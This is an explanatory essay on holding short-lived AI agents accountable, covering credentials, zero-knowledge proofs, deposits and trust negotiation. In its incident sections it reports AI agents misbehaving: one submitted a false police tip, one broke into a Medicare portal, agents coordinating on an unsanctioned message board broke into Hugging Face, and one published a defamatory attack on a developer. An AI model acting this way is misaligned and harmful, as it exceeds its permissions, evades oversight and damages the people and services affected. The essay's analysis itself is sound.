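# Accountability for short-lived AI agents that services cannot identify in advance

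## Why short-lived agents do not fit ordinary accounts

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It reads web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and calls other software to pursue a goal someone has set. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the person or company that runs its software, who may also be the principal. A service is any website, interface or other resource that receives requests from the agent and must decide whether to allow them.

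Many agents are short-lived. An operator starts one for a single task or session, ends it afterwards, and starts a new one for the next. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, want identification schemes to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as agents that exist for 20 years. A service that deals with a short-lived agent has no earlier record of it and will probably never deal with it again. If the agent does damage, there is nothing left to question, suspend or fine once it has ended. The problem is how the service can still hold somebody accountable for what the agent did.

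### What an account does

Online services mostly solved this problem for people by giving them accounts. Before using a service, a person enrols by providing something that is inconvenient to fake in bulk, such as a phone number, a payment card or a passport scan. The person then logs in, typically with a password, which gives the service reason to think they are the one who enrolled. The service records every booking or purchase under the account that made it. When it finds abuse in these records, it suspends the account or passes the enrolment details to a bank or the police.

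Each step depends on the one before. A log entry is only as reliable as the login behind it, and suspension is a penalty only if enrolling again is slow or expensive. The arrangement also relies on facts about people that designers never needed to specify. A person lives for decades, exists in one copy, and will probably want the account again next month.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, compares human and AI identity on four counts: basis, persistence, verification and legal standing. A human identity rests on a living body, which continues through time and can be recognised by its fingerprints and face. An agent's identity rests on model weights, instructions and login details, all of which somebody can change. The agent's working context often resets, and identical inputs can produce different behaviour. It also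 has no legal personhood, so any penalty has to fall on a person or organisation behind it.

### A clinic and an agent that lives for 90 seconds

Suppose a patient asks an assistant app to find an appointment this week. The app's operator starts an agent, which finds a clinic that neither it nor the patient has contacted before. The agent reads the list of free slots, books Thursday at 10:20, leaves the patient's contact details and shuts down 90 seconds after it started. Meanwhile, the same operator is running several thousand identical agents on the same machines, some for other patients and some for people who want a restaurant table.

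The clinic wants this booking, but a dishonest agent could use the same route to reserve every slot in the week under invented names. If the clinic has 40 slots, 40 agents can take one each, and each booking looks just like the patient's. The receptionist finds out when no patients arrive. Whoever started the agents might hope to resell the slots or might want to harm the clinic. An agent could also cause milder harm without ill will, by holding six slots while it works out which one suits the patient best.

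### Where the steps break

Ordinary accounts first fail at enrolment. If the clinic makes the agent register as a new patient would, with the receptionist checking the registration the next morning, an honest agent will be gone before the check. The clinic could instead let any software register itself on the spot.

Developers have already tried instant registration in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its dynamic client registration procedure let any program sign up with a server and receive login details at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls the result a critical security flaw because clients appear "without any link to a real developer, organization, or accountable party". Each of the 40 dishonest agents would be able to register.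 Under one proposed fix, the software's maker publishes a description of it at a web address, and the server fetches and checks that description. The clinic could then learn which assistant app was calling, but not whom it was acting for or which of several thousand running copies had made the booking.

Agents without their own accounts commonly borrow a person's login. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (passwords for programs), and the rest let them inherit human credentials. The patient has no login at the clinic to lend. Where a login does exist, lending it makes the log misleading, because South observes that services often record an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. If the agent books the wrong treatment, the clinic's records then show that the patient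 booked it.

Without any login, the clinic's log holds a time, a network address and the contents of the form. The address belongs to the operator, or to the cloud company that rents out the machines, and thousands of agents may share it. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people run together as an agent's identity:

- the model, meaning the trained weights;
- the agent, meaning that model with particular instructions and tools;
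- the workload, meaning one running process on one machine;
- the delegated authority, meaning what a principal has permitted.

After 40 false bookings, the clinic wants to know on whose authority the agents acted, or at least which processes made the bookings. It can guess at most the model or the product from its log, and the patient's honest agent may use the same model and product.

The SPIFFE standard lets engineers tell running processes apart by giving each one its own short-lived certificate, without enrolling each separately. Otsuka and colleagues rate it ready for production use, but it depends on knowing and controlling the machines the processes run on. A clinic cannot see into a stranger's data centre, so it would have to take the operator's word for what is running there.

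The remaining option is suspension. South explains that administrators inside a company retire an agent by deleting its identity from every connected system, so that no permission survives. The clinic can delete a registration too, but the agent behind it ended on Tuesday, and the next one arrives with a new registration. If the clinic blocks the network address, it also turns away thousands of honest agents, including the patient's. Good conduct doesn't accumulate as it does in an account, either. Ten thousand orderly bookings are some evidence about a product, but much weaker evidence about the copy now requesting a slot, because its instructions may come from someone else.

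South judges that existing identity frameworks work well where one organisation controls both the agents and the tools they use, and Otsuka and colleagues find authentication fairly mature. Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion that identity infrastructure for agents cannot be an extension of the kind built for humans, and must be designed from first principles, therefore looks too strong. Problems arise mainly where the agent and the service have no common administrator, a case that standard-setters have tended to leave for later. For example, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, plan a project on identifying, authorising and logging agents within enterprises, and exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from its first phase.

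### Three incidents from 2026

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how attribution works in practice. In all three, an AI company was running the agents itself for training or testing.

On 18 July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked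 as spam and never forwarded.

The operator noticed the tip and attributed it to an AI model. The police did not know that a model had sent it, but the tip had been marked as spam and so stayed out of the investigation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended model actions. The company notified each government agency involved and chose not to name the affected organisations publicly, partly at their request.

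The Australian case took about as long. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

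The agent had used no private account or password, so the agency had no account to trace or suspend. OpenAI, however, found the incident in its own records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

The third incident was larger. OpenAI agents spent several days in July breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating through a message board that nobody had sanctioned. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) reports about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment), over 7 to 13 July. Hadfield and colleagues write that the agents could "eventually" be traced to OpenAI, but do not say how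 long this took or who made the connection. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in, but outside investigators were also needed to work out what the agents had done and why. Two investigators from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period they examined.

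These cases were favourable for attribution because the operator was a large company with extensive records, was also the principal, and came forward. An operator who had sent an agent to steal from the Medicare portal would not have reported it to Services Australia. The sample is also skewed, because the press does not learn of incidents that the operator does not report and the service does not detect. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes further intrusions that came to light when the operator reviewed its own tests. The 81 and 83 days are therefore a poor guide to how long attribution would take against an operator with something to hide. Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases involving people who cover their tracks, or AIs with no human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored machines.

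### Keys, signatures and credentials

A service that cannot wait 80 days for a letter from the operator needs something it can check in the request itself. Cryptography offers several options, nearly all of which start from a pair of keys, two large numbers that a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

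If the clinic sends the agent a fresh random number and gets it back correctly signed, the clinic knows that whoever answered can use the private key, but not how many others can. A key is data, so copying an agent may also copy its key. This is why Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running agent without tying it to particular hardware.

The clinic also cannot learn anything about a key's owner from the key alone. For that it needs a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about its holder. The issuer signs the statement, the holder presents it, and the verifier (here the clinic) checks it. Suppose the patient joined a health insurer years ago. The insurer signs a statement that the holder of a certain public key has cover until December. The agent passes this statement to the clinic and signs the clinic's random number with the matching private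 key. The clinic checks the insurer's signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the number, and can then accept that the request comes from someone holding an insured patient's key.

The patient never enrolled at the clinic but had enrolled with the insurer years earlier, so the arrangement is only as good as the clinic's reasons for trusting that insurer. An agent with the patient's own key can also do anything the patient can do with it. The patient can grant less power by using a delegation credential, which authorises one agent to do specified things for a specified time.

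An ordinary credential also exposes the same public key at every clinic, so clinics that compare records can follow the patient around. The remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. A protocol that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how this is possible. With it the agent can prove that it knows a private key without disclosing the key. In toy numbers:

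1. Everyone agrees to work with remainders after division by 23, and with powers of 2, which repeat after 11 steps. The private key is x = 7. The public key is y = 2^7 = 128, which leaves remainder 13.
2. The agent picks a random number r = 5, keeps it secret, and sends t = 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
3. The clinic replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
4. The agent returns s = r + c·x = 26, which leaves 4 after division by 11.
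5. The clinic checks that 2^s equals t·y^c. The left side is 2^4 = 16. The right side is 9·13^3, which also leaves 16.

An impostor who doesn't know x can prepare a t that works for one guessed challenge, and so passes one time in 11. With realistically large numbers, the chance is negligible. The clinic learns nothing about x, because the random r masks it. The clinic could have written a convincing exchange on its own by choosing c and s first and then calculating t to fit, so a record of the exchange cannot contain anything the clinic did not already have. Anonymous credentials use more elaborate proofs of the same family, which cover statements such as "I hold a valid credential from this insurer" without revealing which credential it is.

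All of this serves authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation is the separate decision whether to allow it. South treats authorisation as the central question for any service, with authentication supplying the "who" needed to answer it. When an agent acts for a user, authentication covers both the agent software and the user, including the user's intention to delegate. Even a perfectly authenticated agent may lack permission to see another patient's file. A service can also authorise a request while knowing very little about who is asking. The clinic lets anyone read its opening hours, and for a booking it might ask only for proof of insurance and limit each patient to one slot, neither of which requires a name.

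## What accountability means and whether it requires a name

The clinic can limit each insured patient to one slot without learning any names. It can also hold someone accountable for abusing the slots under some of the definitions of accountability that political scientists and computer scientists have proposed, but not under others.

### An actor who answers to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or a journalist, need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who finds waste, for instance, usually relies on parliament to pressure the minister.

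Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. The possibility is enough, so a minister whom parliament questions and then forgives has still been held accountable.

The clinic cannot question an agent that shut down on Tuesday, but it could question the operator or the principal if it could reach them. Bovens was writing about European officials and public bodies, whom anyone can identify, so the question of names hardly arises. But his definition does require someone who is still around to answer. A person writing from an anonymous email address could do that, although the clinic would struggle to make them reply or to impose any consequences.

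Accountability is easily confused with identification, authentication, transparency, prevention and liability. If the clinic identifies a principal, it knows which person that is, whereas authenticating a request may show only that the sender holds a certain key. Neither penalizes an abuser. Transparency lets people see what an agent did, which Bovens considers useful for accountability but insufficient, because no particular forum has to examine the record. Prevention blocks an action before it happens, as when the booking page doesn't let a patient reserve a second slot. Liability is a legal responsibility for harm, typically a duty to pay for it. A principal can be liable to the clinic and still avoid paying because the clinic doesn't know whom to sue. Someone can also lose their booking privileges without having broken any law.

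### Punishment without a name

*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) proposes a working definition meant to also cover anonymous participants in computer systems. An entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, "with some non-zero probability it is, or could be, punished". The definition does not require anyone to demand an explanation. A companion paper, *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011), states explicitly that the violator must be punishable but need not be identified.

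The definition therefore depends on what counts as punishment. In the formal model, a system's history is a sequence of events. Each participant assigns every complete history a utility, a number for how well they do in it. Punishment leaves the violator worse off than they would have been without the violation.

Punishment often depends on somebody reacting to the violation, which is called mediated punishment in the model. In the companion paper's example, Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000 and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. To decide whether a fine punishes him, one removes the theft and everything it caused from the history, and keeps the rest. Bob would still have won the lottery, so the fine has to exceed the $5,000 he made from the book. It also has to result from the theft, so a bill he would have received anyway doesn't count, however large.

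Punishment can also be automatic, without anyone finding out about the violation. In a second-price auction, two people submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. Suppose the policy requires people to bid what the object is worth to them, and a woman who values it at 100 bids 130. If her rival bids 120, she wins, pays 120 and is 20 worse off than if she had been honest. If she instead bids 80 and her rival bids 90, she loses the auction and misses a gain of 10. Lying makes no difference when the rival's bid falls outside the gap between her true value and her false bid, so lying makes her worse off on average.

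The computer scientist Butler Lampson's proposal for reducing spam, which Feigenbaum and colleagues analyse, is an example closer to the clinic's problem. A stranger's email carries a link that a trusted third party has certified. If the recipient considers the message spam, they click the link and the sender pays a dollar to charity. The recipient doesn't need to know who the sender is, though the third party may. Spam can still be profitable under this scheme. A mailing that brings in $3,000 and provokes 2,000 clicks makes a profit of $1,000.

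Both 2011 papers acknowledge that this use of the word may seem odd, because being accountable suggests standing up to be counted. They suggest that "deterrence" or "deterrability" might be a better term for the general idea. The disagreement over whether accountability requires a name is therefore only partly about vocabulary. Victims sometimes need to know what happened, and they can't learn that from a forfeited dollar. For example, Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal only after OpenAI wrote to it. A clinic with 40 false bookings has less need for an explanation and would mostly want the bookings to stop.

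### What a sanction has to cost, and whom

A non-zero probability of punishment is a weak requirement for accountability. Feigenbaum and colleagues leave open whether the threshold should be higher, perhaps one half. Deterrence also depends on the size of the sanction.

Suppose a false booking brings its sender a gain G of 20, in some currency, and the clinic catches and sanctions one cheat in four, so that the probability p is 0.25. A sanction S deters someone who weighs average gains against average losses only if

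p × S > G.

S must therefore exceed 20 / 0.25 = 80. With a sanction of 30, a cheat whom the clinic catches ends up 10 worse off than if they had been honest, which is enough for punishment, and so for accountability, in the formal model. But cheating still earns 20 − 0.25 × 30 = 12.50 on average, so a sender can be accountable on the 2011 definition and still have an incentive to cheat. If the clinic can also cancel a caught cheat's booking before anyone resells it, the cheat loses the gain and S only has to exceed 60.

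The agent itself cannot pay any of this. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that liability cannot deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. The sanction has to fall on something that lasts longer, and each candidate has a ceiling:

- A deposit can cost the sender no more than the amount they put down. Here that must be more than 80, and honest patients have to put down the same amount. If the clinic wrongly keeps one honest deposit in a hundred, honest patients lose at least 0.80 per booking on average.
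- A quota, such as three bookings a month, is worth whatever the sender would have done with the rest of it.
- A credential is worth what it costs to replace. If a new one costs 5, cancelling the old one is a sanction of 5.
- An operator's reputation may be worth millions, but the operator loses it only if other services hear about the abuse and know whose agent it was.
- A principal can lose money or even liberty. To impose that loss, somebody has to find the principal and think it worth the trouble, so S may be very large while p is tiny.

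The more firmly a system ties a principal to the identity they used, the more a sanction affects them. *Open vs. Closed Systems for Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2014) bases its model on this tie and distinguishes systems by the extent to which they require it for participation.

Sanctions are also more reliable when they apply to something that many agents share. Suppose one principal has 40 agents, each making a false booking worth 20, and the clinic has an independent one in four chance of catching each. If every agent has its own deposit, each deposit must exceed 80 to deter the principal, for a total of more than 3,200. If all 40 depend on one credential, the chance that the clinic catches none of them is 0.75^40, or about 1 in 100,000, so a single loss of slightly more than 800 is enough to deter the whole scheme. The clinic doesn't need the principal's name for this,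 but it does need to know that the 40 agents belong together.

A service can take this too far and punish everyone who shares something with the culprit, as the clinic would if it blocked the operator's network address. For this reason, Dillbary and Miceli's (2023) model of collective punishment includes the size of the punished group as well as the usual variables, the probability and severity of punishment.

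### Does only a traceable person carry legal force?

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, defend a more demanding view. The paper describes a Chinese national system that ties agents to verified people while hiding those people from the services they use. It distinguishes four conceptions of accountability, based on transparency, reputation, prevention and attribution, and argues that only attribution carries legal force. The argument runs roughly as follows:

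1. Some actions by agents have legal consequences, such as fraud, wrongful injury or breach of contract. The thesis covers only these.
2. A person harmed by such an action needs a legal remedy, and for that they need a defendant.
3. Transparency doesn't supply a defendant, because people can watch everything an anonymous agent does without learning who is responsible for it.
4. A bad reputation may deter an agent's principal and warn others, but it does not compensate the victim.
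5. Prevention sometimes fails, and the victim needs a remedy for the harm that gets through.
6. Attribution supplies a reliable path, open only through due legal process, from the action to a definite legal person. One record must link the action to the agent and another must link the agent to its principal.

The authors come from the company Red Date Technology and three Chinese state bodies, two of which operate the system. They acknowledge that assessing a system they built raises a concern about independence. Their thesis also favours the kind of accountability that their system supplies. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to check whether the list of four leaves anything out.

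The argument leaves out deposits. Suppose the clinic's terms say that a patient who books under a false name forfeits 80, and a payment company holds the money. When a false booking comes to light, the company pays the clinic. The payment comes after the event, so it isn't prevention. It also doesn't rely on reputation, because it works even if the clinic never hears of the sender again, and no one traces the sender. Yet the clinic is compensated, and premise 4 is right that a damaged reputation can't do that. (In Lampson's version the money goes to a charity, which would deter without compensating.) If there is a dispute, the person who wants the 80 back has a reason to come forward. But no patient would put down enough to cover the theft of the clinic's medical records, and for a harm that large premise 2 is hard to reject.

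Operator liability doesn't contradict the thesis, but it changes whose name matters. If the law makes the company that runs the agents pay for the harm they do, the clinic needs the company's name but not the patient's. In the system that He and colleagues describe, the principal runs the agent on their own equipment and so is also the operator, whereas with a commercial assistant app the operator is a company.

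Existing law is not well prepared for this. Cheong and colleagues point out that the firms that train, host and adapt a model all shape what the agent does, but few of them leave evidence of their part. The rule that employers answer for their employees also fits poorly, because courts decide whether an employee was acting within the scope of the job by looking for signs such as drunkenness or personal motives, which software does not show. Cheong and colleagues suggest remedies that include strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defined kinds of harm, and shifting the burden of proof to whoever holds the evidence. Both would make a named operator a more useful defendant and make it less urgent to trace the person behind that operator.

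Attribution helps least with small harms, because even a perfectly reliable way to trace an agent to its principal makes little difference if it is rarely used. *Freedom of Speech*, a 2021 set of Columbia University lecture slides on US law, notes that a victim can subpoena third parties for information but generally needs a real lawsuit first, and that the law does not deal with trifles. A clinic that has lost 20 is unlikely to sue. If it sued in one of every thousand such cases and always won, the sanction would have to exceed 20,000 to deter a gain of 20.

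The Chinese design may even make small abuses harder to deal with. He et al. concede that because a platform never learns a principal's name, it can't recognise repeat offenders or stop a banned principal from returning with a newly linked agent. The central registry can cut off all of a principal's agents without revealing who the principal is, but only after a formal request from an authorised government agency, which a clinic with a few false bookings would presumably not get.

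The thesis therefore holds for harms that are serious enough to take to court and too large for any deposit to cover. For those harms it is close to true by definition, since a lawsuit needs someone to sue. He and colleagues go further, writing that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides "immunity". That is wrong for someone who has just forfeited a deposit of 80, but nearly right if that person stole a clinic's records and lost only the deposit.

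### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites, claims in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that a system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. It calls this the "rate limit trilemma".

The open web is decentralised and anonymous, and a client that a website blocks can return under a new account with its reputation intact. Buttons that let people log in with an account from another service are decentralised and accountable, but reveal people's activity to a third party. Combining anonymity with accountability probably takes governance, rules and enforcement. Cloudflare says that no widely deployed system provides both for the same actor. The closest precedent it can find is the certificate system browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. The comparison is loose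 because each certificate names a website, though not necessarily the person behind it.

Cloudflare observes that the three properties conflict in deployed systems, but its post doesn't define them or prove that they must conflict. Cloudflare also doesn't treat the conflict as final. It proposes a web that is "privacy-preserving, open, accountable" and admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build it.

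The meaning of "accountable" also shifts from one pair to the next. The open web is said to lack accountability because a blocked client loses nothing, which treats accountability as punishment, as Feigenbaum and colleagues define it. Login buttons are said to provide it because "everyone knows who you are", which is identification. If accountability always meant identification, nothing could be both anonymous and accountable by definition. The claim is interesting only if accountability means punishment, and deposits may be a counterexample to that version. Many competing companies could hold the deposits, and clinics could choose which companies to trust, without anyone learning the patients' names.

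That arrangement is decentralised if the word means only that there is no single gatekeeper, though people must still trust companies with their money. Cloudflare seems to want decentralisation in this weaker sense, since it describes an open market of credential issuers that websites can choose from.

A narrower version of the trilemma does follow from the deterrence inequality. Let c be what a banned sender must spend to get back to where they were, including the time it takes to rebuild a good record. If a sanction can reach only the identity that misbehaved, S can't be larger than c, because the sender can abandon that identity and start again. Deterrence then requires p × c > G. If anyone can create unlimited identities for free and services treat newcomers as well as everyone else, c is zero and no sanction of this kind works. Such sanctions therefore depend on something scarce, such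 as money or a credential that an issuer gives each person only once. Neither requires giving the clinic anyone's name.

### An agent whose operator nobody knew

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh found out how much a victim can do while the person behind an agent is unknown. Shambaugh is a software developer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project received a proposal for a small performance improvement from an account on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. Willison (2026) recounted on 12 February that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw software, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

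*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of blog posts by Shambaugh, describes how he responded to the attack. The project had already refused the agent's code under its policy that a human must be involved in new contributions. Shambaugh published his own account the same day to counter the attack. This helped, although about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, typically where people had read its post and not his. With a reader's help, he also analysed the account's public activity and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. He could learn from these records what the agent had done, but they did not help him find its operator.

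He then appealed to the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked. To prove ownership, they were to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would have let him authenticate the owner and question them without learning who they were. Meanwhile, the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* (2026) reports that he called the affair a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh, the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said he had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

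This was roughly an account in Bovens's sense, but it lacked the obligation and the consequences. Shambaugh couldn't verify it either. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and soon afterwards its GitHub account was no longer active. If that was the whole penalty, the operator lost an account that he could replace in minutes.

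Shambaugh offers a contrast from the same week, when the technology site Ars Technica covered his story with quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error in a statement that drew more than 1,300 reader comments, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh could complain to a named publisher that had a reputation to protect.

Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", but he had shown only that he couldn't trace it from public information. GitHub and the model providers may have held email addresses, payment details or network addresses, and a court might have ordered them to hand these over. Getting such an order would have meant paying for a lawsuit over a blog post that a program might have written. He instead called for rules on operator liability and on tracing agents to their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them.

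The case supports He and colleagues better than the clinic's false bookings do. If matplotlib had demanded a deposit with each contribution, it could have kept the money when an agent wasted its volunteers' time. But the agent harmed Shambaugh by publishing an attack on a blog, where it needed neither a deposit nor a credential. Even the Chinese system would have helped only if the agent had been linked to it and had signed the post or shown a credential to publish it. He and colleagues say that other harms can be tied to an agent only through conventional evidence. The MJ Rathbun agent was also easier to pursue than a short-lived one, because it kept the same account and blog for days. If the operator had started a new agent under a new name for each contribution, Shambaugh would have had no 59-hour record to analyse and no account on which to ask its owner to post a key.

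## Trust negotiation between strangers

When an operator starts a new agent for every task, a service has no history of that agent and can judge it only by what it proves during the visit. *Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) describes how two programs with no earlier contact could decide on that basis whether to deal with each other. Services at the time either recognised a client's identity or gave it a permission in advance, and both methods depend on earlier contact. In trust negotiation, a service admits a stranger that proves it has certain properties, such as insurance or a good credit rating, and may never learn its name. One of the paper's motivating cases was a software agent that a business sends out to look for new suppliers.

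### Credentials that need protection themselves

The parties in a trust negotiation present credentials as evidence, and these credentials can form chains. If the clinic has never heard of the patient's insurer, the agent can add a second credential in which the national insurance regulator vouches for the insurer. The clinic then has to trust only the regulator.

Credentials can also be private. A patient may not want to show proof of insurance, let alone a medical certificate, to every website that asks. Earlier systems made users decide which credentials each new service could see, without helping them judge the service. Winsborough and colleagues treat each credential as a protected resource, like the service itself. The clinic has a policy stating what a visitor must prove to get a booking. The patient's agent has a disclosure policy in the same form for each credential, stating what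 the clinic must prove to see it. A credential is unlocked once the other side has met the credential's policy, and unprotected if anyone may see it.

Each credential needs its own policy. If the agent set the same condition for disclosing every credential, it would answer each of the clinic's requests with the same counter-request, and the negotiation would not progress.

In a negotiation, the two sides take turns sending credentials, requests for credentials, or both. A negotiation strategy is the rule a program follows to choose what to send, what to ask for and when to give up. An ideal strategy succeeds whenever both sides' policies allow it, stops when they don't, reveals nothing unnecessary and finishes in a reasonable number of messages. Winsborough and colleagues analysed two strategies, and neither meets all of these criteria.

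### Booking a slot in four messages or six

Suppose the patient's agent carries three credentials. Anyone may see the student card, but only a licensed clinic may see the proof of insurance or the disability certificate. The clinic shows its licence and tax registration to anyone. It gives appointments only to people with insurance.

Under the eager strategy, each side sends everything that is currently unlocked, whether or not the other side has asked for it:

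1. The agent asks for Thursday at 10:20 and attaches the student card.
2. The clinic has not seen any proof of insurance, so it sends its licence and tax registration.
3. The licence unlocks the agent's other two credentials. The agent repeats its request and attaches all three.
4. The clinic checks the insurance and books the slot.

Winsborough and colleagues prove that the eager strategy succeeds whenever any strategy would, and that no other strategy uses fewer messages. If the client has *a* credentials and the server has *b*, they exchange at most 2 × min(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) credential messages, which is six in this example. But the clinic also learns that the patient is a student and has a disability, neither of which it needed to know.

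Under the parsimonious strategy, the two sides first exchange requests and send no credentials until they know that the negotiation will succeed:

1. The agent asks for Thursday at 10:20 and attaches nothing.
2. The clinic replies that it needs proof of insurance.
3. The agent replies that it first needs proof of a licence.
4. The clinic sends its licence.
5. The agent repeats its request and attaches the proof of insurance.
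6. The clinic books the slot.

Winsborough and colleagues call the third message the point of confidence. Success is now certain because the agent has asked for something that the clinic can show to anyone. The two sides then work back through the earlier requests, answering each with as few credentials as will satisfy it. If the clinic had no licence, the negotiation would end before either side had shown a credential.

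The parsimonious strategy can require more messages than the eager one without reducing what is disclosed. In an example from Winsborough and colleagues, a manufacturer arranges to ship five tons of cargo from Hong Kong to Vancouver. The negotiation takes six stages with the eager strategy and eight with the parsimonious one, but the two sides exchange the same seven credentials either way because all of them are relevant. The parsimonious strategy also does not always reveal as little as possible overall. In another small example, the client releases three credentials where two might have been enough, because it cannot know which of two acceptable credentials the server will send back.

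A personal agent probably carries many credentials unrelated to its task, so it has more to gain from parsimony than the manufacturer did. An agent that lives for 90 seconds has ample time for two more messages. For the 20-millisecond agents that Hadfield and colleagues have in mind, even four messages could be too many, because a single round trip across an ocean takes longer than 20 milliseconds.

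### When neither side will go first

Suppose the clinic treats addiction. Its licence names the treatment and the building, and because people have harassed its patients, the clinic shows the licence only to visitors who prove they are insured. The agent still shows proof of insurance only to licensed clinics. With the eager strategy, the two sides exchange a student card and a tax registration and then stop. With the parsimonious strategy, the clinic keeps asking for proof of insurance and the agent keeps asking for the licence until the agent gives up. The negotiation fails even though exchanging both credentials would break neither side's policy.

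*Automated Trust Negotiation Using Cryptographic Credentials* (Li, Li and Winsborough, 2005) describes a negotiation framework that can use cryptographic tools when it meets an obstacle of this kind. The tool for circular policies is an oblivious signature-based envelope, which Ninghui Li, Wenliang Du and Dan Boneh introduced in 2003. It encrypts a message so that the recipient can read it only if they hold a particular issuer's signature on a particular statement. The sender doesn't find out whether the recipient could read it.

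To break the deadlock, the agent sends the clinic the text of its insurance statement without the insurer's signature. Anyone could have typed this text, so it doesn't prove that the agent is insured. The clinic encrypts its licence so that only someone with the insurer's signature on that text can decrypt it. The agent decrypts the licence and checks it. The clinic has now met the agent's policy, so the agent sends the signed credential. The clinic has also followed its own policy, because nobody without insurance could have read the licence.

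One version of the envelope uses RSA signatures. In a small example, the insurer's public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and all calculations use remainders after division by 33. A standard procedure turns the insurance statement into the number h = 2. The insurer's signature on it is σ = 29, because 29^3 leaves remainder 2. With realistically large numbers, only the insurer could find this cube root.

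1. The agent picks a secret number x = 6 and sends η = σ·h^x = 29·64, which leaves 8.
2. The clinic picks a secret number y = 3 and computes an encryption key, (η^e / h)^y. Here η^e / h is 512 / 2 = 256, which leaves 25, and 25^3 leaves 16.
3. The clinic encrypts its licence with the key 16 and sends it together with Z = h^(e·y) = 2^9, which leaves 17.
4. The agent computes Z^x = 17^6, which also leaves 16, and decrypts the licence.

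This works because σ^e equals h. When the clinic divides by h, it removes the signature's contribution, and both sides end up with h^(e·x·y). Someone without the signature can still send a number in step 1 but has no practical way to compute the resulting key. The clinic can't tell whether the sender has the signature, because the random x masks it.

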